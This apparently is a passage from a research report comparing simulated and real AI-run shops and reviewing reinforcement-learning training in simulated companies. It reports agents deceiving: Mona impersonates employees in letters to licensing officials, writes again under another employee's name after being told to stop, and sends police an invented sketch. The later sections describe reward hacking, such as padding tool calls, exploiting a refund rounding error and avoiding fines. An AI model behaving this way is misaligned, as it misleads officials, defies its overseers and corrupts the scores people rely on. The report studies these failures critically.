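| Physical work | A language model follows instructions | Staff use their own judgement, and premises have limits | Only confusion about deliveries |
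| Law and permits | No officials to deal with | Contracts, wages, permits and licences | No |
| Fraud | No deliberate cheating | Customers make false claims | No. The second version added dishonest suppliers |
| Starting again | Unlimited new runs | Losses remain, but people can intervene | Not applicable |

The simulation was best at revealing lapses of memory and false beliefs. Claudius invented a colleague and emailed security, much as simulated agents had made mistakes about deliveries and tried to file a report with the FBI. Luna similarly lost a rota and forgot a policy. The causes may differ, though. An Andon Labs employee attributed Mona's strange orders to older orders dropping out of its context window, the limited amount of text a model can consider at once. In the first Vending-Bench, full memories did not seem to cause the breakdowns.

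The simulation's biggest omission was conversation with customers. They could refuse a high price by not buying, but they could not ask for a discount, claim that a colleague had received one, or persuade the agent to stock tungsten. Anthropic and Andon Labs both think that training models to be helpful makes them too willing to please customers. A demand formula cannot test this, however accurate its elasticities are. The tests of customer-service agents showed a milder version of this gap, since the simulated customers were more polite and less likely to push back than the human ones.

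Most of the evidence on suppliers comes from the later businesses. *On Running a Real Business*, a post published in Luna's name 13 days into the project, mentions vendors who stopped replying and cost data that conflicted with the prices Luna wanted to charge. When a language model plays the supplier and answers every email, purchasing is too easy in that respect, even if the model bargains hard.

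The language model that did the physical work in the first simulation had no customers to serve and no reason to question an order. The real staff caught some mistakes, such as the eggs, and made others harmless by ignoring them. In photographs of the floor, Luna repeatedly mistook a built-in electrical cover for a loose coaster and asked a clerk to remove it. A simulation that gives the agent an accurate written description of the shop would not produce that error.

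Mona's dealings with Swedish authorities caused problems that could not arise in the simulated shop. When it applied to the police for outdoor seating, it included an invented sketch of the street. Willison criticizes this because public officials had not agreed to take part in the experiment. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that Mona also wrote to the alcohol licensing office under an Andon Labs employee's name and, after being told to stop, wrote again under another employee's name. It did this because it thought officials would answer a person faster. Agents in simulations had also lied to suppliers for commercial advantage, but those lies didn't waste real people's time.

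Adding dishonest suppliers to the second version was reasonable, but the real agents lost money mainly to customers. Claudius's customers invented votes and exploited mistakes in its arithmetic. A simulation could have a language model play a customer who tries a series of tricks. It would need new tricks regularly, because Anthropic's employees moved on to other tricks when haggling became less interesting.

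People sometimes stepped in to help the real agents, whereas nobody rescues a simulated business. Andon Labs reminded Luna of its policy, and human reviewers stopped Claude Sonnet 4 from sending an email to MIT that offered to license its algorithms. In the happy-hour case, a question from outside led the agent to cancel orders that would have bankrupted it many times over. Without this help, the real agents would have lost more than they did. Unlike a real shop, however, a simulation can replay the same month with a different model.

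### How far this evidence goes

The real businesses are too few and too unusual to show how well agents run shops in general. The vending machines stood in the offices of AI companies and similar firms, where people often tried to fool the agent several times a day. Andon Labs acknowledges that this may make the tests less realistic but considers it worthwhile because it reveals more safety problems. Ordinary office workers might make fewer odd requests, such as for tungsten cubes, but they might also lose interest once the novelty wore off.

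The boutique attracts people who want to see an AI at work, and a shop assistant told Axios, "We're not pushing sales" (*We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to*, 2026). In *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human Employee*, Barmann (2026) saw no clear purpose for the shop beyond marketing Andon Labs. That is a little unfair, since the shop has exposed real weaknesses. But Andon Labs tests AI agents and benefits from the publicity even if the shop sells very little, so losses matter less to it than to an owner who depends on a shop for a living.

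There is also no control group. A person running the boutique or the café with the same rent, budget and location might have lost money too. Different models ran the profitable vending machines and the loss-making shops, so comparing the two does not show whether agents are worse at running shops or shops are harder to run. According to *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026), a Japanese summary of a company post, Andon Labs says that the leading models could run vending machines at a profit by the end of 2025, and blames the later losses partly on high rents and wages.

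### A study that would measure the gap

Nobody appears to have published a matched comparison of simulated and real shops. Vending-Bench and Project Vend come close because they share a developer and a similar task, but they used different tools, and the published results do not show the same model running the same shop in both settings. Luna's three-month forecast was recorded in advance, but it came from the agent, not a simulation.

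A better study could start with a group of similar vending machines in ordinary workplaces. For the first few weeks, people would run them and change prices at random, so that the researchers could estimate how customers respond. The researchers would use the sales records to build a simulated copy of each machine. They would then use the same model version, instructions and tools throughout, on both the real and simulated machines.

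Before the agent took over any real machine, researchers would run each simulation many times and publish its predictions, including profit, discounts, stockouts and how many times a person would have to intervene. They would also test a simple hand-written rule in the simulations and on the real machines for comparison. Staff would restock the machines on a fixed schedule and record any other help they gave, including warnings about bad decisions.

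The study should measure the error in each predicted profit and the error in the predicted difference between them. Suppose the simulation predicts a weekly profit of $60 for the agent and $40 for the rule, but the real machines make $10 with the agent and lose $10 with the rule. The simulation overestimates both profits by $50 but correctly predicts that the agent will earn $20 more. A company could use the simulation to choose between the two but not to decide whether the business would be worth running.

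Detecting a difference of $20 would take more machines than Project Vend had. If average weekly profit has a standard deviation of $50 between locations, two groups of six machines would give a standard error of about $29 on the difference between their averages. Reducing that to $10 would take 50 machines in each group. The researchers would need far fewer if they tested both the agent and the rule on each machine, in random order, because the differences between locations would then cancel out. If the difference within a location had a standard deviation of $30, nine machines would give the same $10 standard error.

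If a machine alternates between the agent and the rule, customers who got a free tungsten cube from the agent in May may expect one in June, when the machine follows the rule. Gaps between the turns would help, as would starting some machines with the agent and others with the rule.

Andon Labs may make it easier to find enough businesses. In September 2026, it began offering outsiders a research preview of Pion, the platform behind its own shops, to allow many more real-world experiments. Businesses run on Pion would still need simulated copies, fixed models and published predictions before researchers could use their results to measure the gap.

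## Training agents in simulated companies

Developers also use simulated companies to train models, which is a large part of why AI laboratories pay for company records. In this training, called reinforcement learning, the agent attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and a training program adjusts the model to make the behaviour in the better attempts more likely. In several experiments from the past year, this made a model better at a simulated job. There is less evidence that the improvement carries over to a different simulated company, and very little that it carries over to a real one.

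### From scores to a changed model

A common training method is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The model makes several attempts at the same task from the same starting point, and the program compares them with one another. Each attempt gets an advantage:

advantage = (score − group's mean score) / group's standard deviation

Take the cheese kiosk again, which pays €5 for a cheese, sells it for €10, and has €8 of rent and seven customers a day. Suppose it starts with an empty shelf and any unsold cheese spoils overnight. The model makes four attempts at choosing the day's order:

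| Cheeses ordered | Profit | Difference from mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | €12 | −€5 | −0.82 |
| 5 | €17 | €0 | 0 |
| 7 | €27 | +€10 | +1.63 |
| 10 | €12 | −€5 | −0.82 |

The mean is €17 and the standard deviation is €6.12. The program makes everything the model wrote in the third attempt, including its tool calls, slightly more likely, and everything in the first and last attempts slightly less likely. The attempt that ordered five has no effect because it earned the mean. All parts of an attempt share one advantage, so a pointless email to a supplier in the third attempt would also become more likely.

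The model learns nothing if all four attempts get the same score. This happened when Raghuvanshi and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B, a model with downloadable weights, in StoreBench's clothing store. The official score gives a store zero for business results if it does no better than a store whose manager never acts. The untrained model almost always got that zero, so it had nothing to learn from in the first four training steps. The researchers then let the training score go below zero, so that small losses scored higher than large ones and the model could learn from the difference.

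Training a model to imitate successful runs is simpler, but it can fail badly. In *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*, Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026) describe SMB Bench, a simulated produce wholesaler that an agent runs for 90 days. They trained a model on 65,235 tool calls from the 44 most profitable runs. In 17 of 24 tests, the trained model's run ended early, mostly because it wrote tool calls in the wrong format. The logs contained the stronger models' actions but not their private reasoning, which may explain the failure.

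### One profit figure for a year of decisions

MerchantBench scores an agent only once, after 730 turns that cover a simulated year. Ordinary GRPO would therefore apply the same advantage to every decision in that year, good or bad.

Suppose a well-timed order in March adds €10 to a shop's profit for the year, but other factors make that profit vary between runs with a standard deviation of €500. Estimating the order's value with a standard error of €5 would take about 20,000 runs with the order and 20,000 without it. If each run started on the morning of the order and stopped a week later, the standard deviation might be only €30, and 72 runs of each kind would be enough. Habits are easier to learn than single decisions, because a habit that adds €10 a hundred times a year raises profit by €1,000.

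StoreBench can also score every half-day by the change in the store's net assets. If net assets go from €100 to €92 and then to €127, the scores are −8 and +35, which add up to the final gain of €27. Net assets include stock at its clearance value. If they included only cash, a training method that gives more weight to early rewards would teach the agent to sell what it had and avoid restocking. The half-day scores still don't show which earlier purchase made a sale possible, but the attribution method that Pan and colleagues built into Business Arena could help.

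Scoring one kind of decision by itself can reduce overall profit. Bansal and colleagues first trained a model to restock onions and scored each morning's order separately. The scores rose, but profit over the full 90 days fell. The scoring encouraged large onion orders and ignored their effects on the rest of the business, which had limited storage and one pool of cash for all purchases.

Their later method scored the rest of the run instead. They took saved runs by stronger models, restored the business as it stood on a morning between day 60 and day 85, and had Qwen3.8-27B continue from there four times. An attempt scored 1 if it finished with more profit than the original run, and 0 otherwise. In one case, the original run had lost $3,632:

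| Ordered on days 60–62 (kg) | Customer orders left unfilled (kg) | Profit over 90 days ($) | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,364 | 19.4 | −2,725 | +1 |
| 956 | 29.5 | −2,883 | +1 |
| 667 | 109.7 | −3,725 | −1 |
| 642 | 60.0 | −3,737 | −1 |

The third attempt turned off emergency purchases that would have protected customers from shortages, and the fourth ran out of cash. All four lost money, but training reinforced the first two because they lost less than the original.

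Bansal and colleagues used pass-or-fail scores partly because dollar scores had been misleading in training. A run that crashed counted as a loss of $65,000. If one of four attempts crashed and the other three each lost $20,000, the mean would be −$31,250, and those three would look like successes because they were above it. On the same starting mornings, the share of attempts that finished fell to 69% with dollar scores, compared with 94% with pass-or-fail scores.

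### New tasks in the same company

Improvement is easiest to demonstrate on new tasks in the same simulated company where the model trained. Surge AI, which supplies training data and environments, built CoreCraft, a fictional online seller of computer parts with more than 2,500 records and 23 tools. *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) describes using it to train GLM 4.6, a 357-billion-parameter model. The environment is unrelated to the consultancy simulation also called EnterpriseBench.

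The researchers divided the tasks at random into 1,000 for training and 150 for testing. The model attempted each training task 16 times, and a language model scored each attempt by the share of expert-written criteria that the final reply met. After one pass through the training tasks, the share of test tasks on which the model met every criterion rose from 25.37% to 36.76%. But the test tasks used the same tools, records and policies as the training tasks, so the model could use knowledge that would not help it in another company, such as where CoreCraft keeps its warranty terms.

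In StoreBench, Raghuvanshi and colleagues trained a model on five tasks lasting 7 to 15 days and tested it on 11 others lasting 30 to 45 days, all in the same store. The average score rose from 0.136 to 0.373, and the share of profitable runs rose from 3% to 72%. The trained model shipped 89% of orders on time, up from 65%, and successfully handled 45% of returns, up from 16%.

The trained model handled routine work more reliably but was still weak at commercial decisions. It rarely changed prices, placed fewer purchase orders than before training, and still scored well below a simple checklist policy, which averaged 0.638. Part of its gain came from working faster. The untrained model used up its limit of 150 turns in 97 of 99 runs and reached only the 33rd half-day on average, while the trained model reached the 47th.

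Some studies test agents only on the tasks used to train them. In *Beyond Next-Token Prediction*, Vissa, Mane and colleagues (2026) trained small models in synthetic copies of Jira and Confluence, two programs for managing projects and documents. The score for creating a Confluence page rose from 0.35 to 1.00, but the researchers measured it on the same few requests they had used for training, so the model could have memorised what those requests needed.

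### Other simulated companies

*Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) notes that researchers mostly test trained agents on tasks and interfaces like those used in training. CoreCraft is an exception:

| Test | GLM 4.6 before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench Retail: customer service in another simulated shop | 68.7% | 76.1% |
| Toolathlon: long tasks across 32 applications | 18.8% | 25.6% |
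| BFCL: several tool calls at once | 91.0% | 95.5% |
| BFCL: simple tool calls | 91.5% | 93.5% |

The retail result comes closest to testing the model in another company, though both companies are shops and both jobs are customer service. The Toolathlon result is more surprising because the tasks include managing servers and marking coursework. The trained model solved 19 of the 108 tasks in all three runs, up from 10 before training.

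Mehta and colleagues credit the quality, diversity and realism of CoreCraft, but they have not yet trained the same model in a cruder version. Practice with tools in almost any environment might have had a similar effect. *PhantomEnvironments* (2026) provides some evidence for this. Its agents trained by searching articles about fictional worlds, which a program generated from simple rules. They improved at answering questions about the real world, and on newer tests they often did better than agents trained on real-world data. The result shows that skills can transfer from an unrealistic environment, although searching articles is very different from running a company.

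Bansal and colleagues trained their model on four simulated wholesalers and tested it on a fifth, unseen one. Its average loss fell from $5,984 to $4,495 a quarter. The difference of $1,489 has a standard error of $1,133, so it could be due to chance. The model's behaviour changed more clearly, as it switched off customer protection once a quarter instead of 5.8 times. But all the wholesalers run on the same program, so this does not show that the model would do better in a company with different rules.

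Better instructions seem to have helped this model more than training did. On the wholesaler used for development, new instructions turned an average loss of $8,599 into an average profit of $1,216, partly because fewer runs ended early. Training then added about $1,200, a gain smaller than its standard error.

Salesforce's Koa is a specialised version of Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Super-120B. *Salesforce Koa* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2026, a different group from CEO-Bench's) describes training it in two stages. The first used simulated work in several fields, including customer support, healthcare and property. The second used simulated conversations generated from specifications of Salesforce's own agents. On CRMAgentBench, a set of 97 simulated sales, marketing and service tasks, the success rate rose from 79% to 87%, or about seven more tasks.

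Koa's results on other tests were mixed:

| Version | Tool calls judged correct on an internal, human-labelled test | BFCL overall | BFCL: correctly calling no tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 81.9% | 64.7% | 71.7% |
| After the first stage | 82.5% | 66.6% | 71.7% |
| After the second stage | 84.2% | 64.3% | 62.7% |
| Compressed for release | 84.8% | 63.9% | 63.8% |

The first stage improved the general BFCL score, but the second cancelled that gain while improving results on Salesforce's own test. The released model's average on τ²-Bench barely changed, from 68.6% before training to 69.3%.

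### Real operations

None of these experiments put a trained language model in charge of a real business. Koa's human-labelled test comes closest, because Salesforce designed it to reflect the tool calls its agents make in production. But the published percentages fit a test of about 350 calls, so the whole gain would be about ten calls, including two that came from compressing the model rather than training it. Chen and colleagues do not report whether Koa's better tool calls improved results for customers.

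The best evidence from a working business concerns a much smaller model that does not use language. In *ORPR*, Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2025) built a stock-ordering model for JD.com, a large Chinese online retailer. They calculated good orders with the help of a simulation that used past demand, costs and delivery times. They then trained the model to imitate those orders and refined its decisions with reinforcement learning.

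In September 2025, the researchers tested the model for a month on 331 snack and cake products, or 3,899 combinations of product and distribution centre. Compared with JD.com's existing algorithm, it reduced the cost of holding stock by about 30% and raised the in-stock rate by 2.29%. This shows that a model trained partly with a simulator can improve a real operation, but the test compared complete systems, so it could not measure how much the simulator contributed.

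Ordering stock is also easier to simulate than setting prices. If a warehouse orders fewer biscuits, customers still want about the same number, so past demand remains a useful guide. A language-model agent that sets prices and bargains with suppliers would need a simulator that models much more accurately, including how customers react to prices and how suppliers negotiate.

Vendors make broader claims. Halluminate says its environments train frontier models on real work in investment banking, private equity and consulting. Its home page presents a benchmark of 88 due-diligence problems but doesn't give scores from before and after training.

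### What a flawed simulator or grader teaches

A loophole does more damage in training than in a test. If an agent finds it by accident in one of sixteen attempts and that attempt scores higher than the others, the training update makes the same behaviour more likely. An agent trained in E-Commerce Bench, for example, could learn to raise its list prices before every sale.

Raghuvanshi and colleagues found several such problems in early versions of StoreBench. An agent could cancel all its open orders at the end of a run without paying fines. In addition, a rounding error of less than a cent made the payment system reject some full refunds but accept smaller ones, so training could have taught the agent to refund customers less than they were owed.

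One of Vissa and colleagues' rewards gave 0.25 points for every tool call, up to 1 point, so an untrained model that called the same tool nine times received full marks. The reward also wrongly denied a bonus to a model that wrote an identification number in the correct format. Training on this reward would have encouraged useless calls and incorrect formatting.

To measure how much agents learn to game their scores, *LOGIGEN* (2026) trained them with two versions of a simulated customer. The same language model played both, but one gave nearly identical replies each time and the other varied them more. Training scores rose faster and higher with the predictable customer, but that agent's ability on τ²-Bench declined as it adapted to the customer's quirks. More varied customers reduced the problem, though they may still be easier to deal with than real people.

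A language model used as a grader brings its own biases into training. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the grader's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise. The noise tends to average out over thousands of attempts, but the bias consistently shifts scores in the same direction. If the grader gives long answers higher scores, the model being trained will learn to write them. CoreCraft's training depends on such a grader. Mehta and colleagues argue that its narrow, factual criteria make it reliable, but they do not report comparing its scores with human ones.

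For questions that needed customer data, Koa's training rewarded an answer only if the model had successfully used a relevant tool. After the second stage, its accuracy at recognising when no available tool was suitable fell from 71.7% to 62.7%, probably because it had learned to use tools too readily. However, the same reward rule also applied in the first stage, when this score did not change.

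Reinforcement learning may also make models more likely to exploit graders in general. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) gave the same tasks to two related models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, and found substantially more exploitation by R1-Zero, which had more reinforcement learning. The comparison covers only two models, so other differences in their training could have contributed.

### Checking how the agent got there

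One remedy is to grade the agent's steps as well as its result. Suppose four attempts all resolve a customer's complaint, but two break a rule by reading another customer's file. If the grader scores only the outcome, all four score 1 and the model learns nothing about privacy. If it deducts 0.5 for breaking the rule, the scores are 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, and the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1.

*RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) tested this approach for agents that make phone calls and handle support requests. Agents trained only on outcomes broke at least one rule in nearly every attempt. Agents trained with penalties for violations followed the rules in almost every attempt and completed just as many tasks.

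Rewards for good steps are harder to design than penalties for bad ones. Li and Shi found that rewarding partial progress helps only if the agent can already make some progress. An agent can also learn to take a step just to earn the reward, as happened when Vissa and colleagues gave points for tool calls. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), which describes a model for scientific work, uses the final result to judge whether the model solved the task, and a separate measure to stop invalid or repeated tool calls from earning credit in an otherwise successful attempt.

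The start-up Plato pays professionals to recreate their jobs as simulations, which it sells. *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company checks both an agent's result and how the agent reached it, including whether it followed the rules. Plato says this stops agents from scoring well by gaming a test. The article gives no results to support that claim, and such checks can catch only the kinds of misconduct their designers anticipated.
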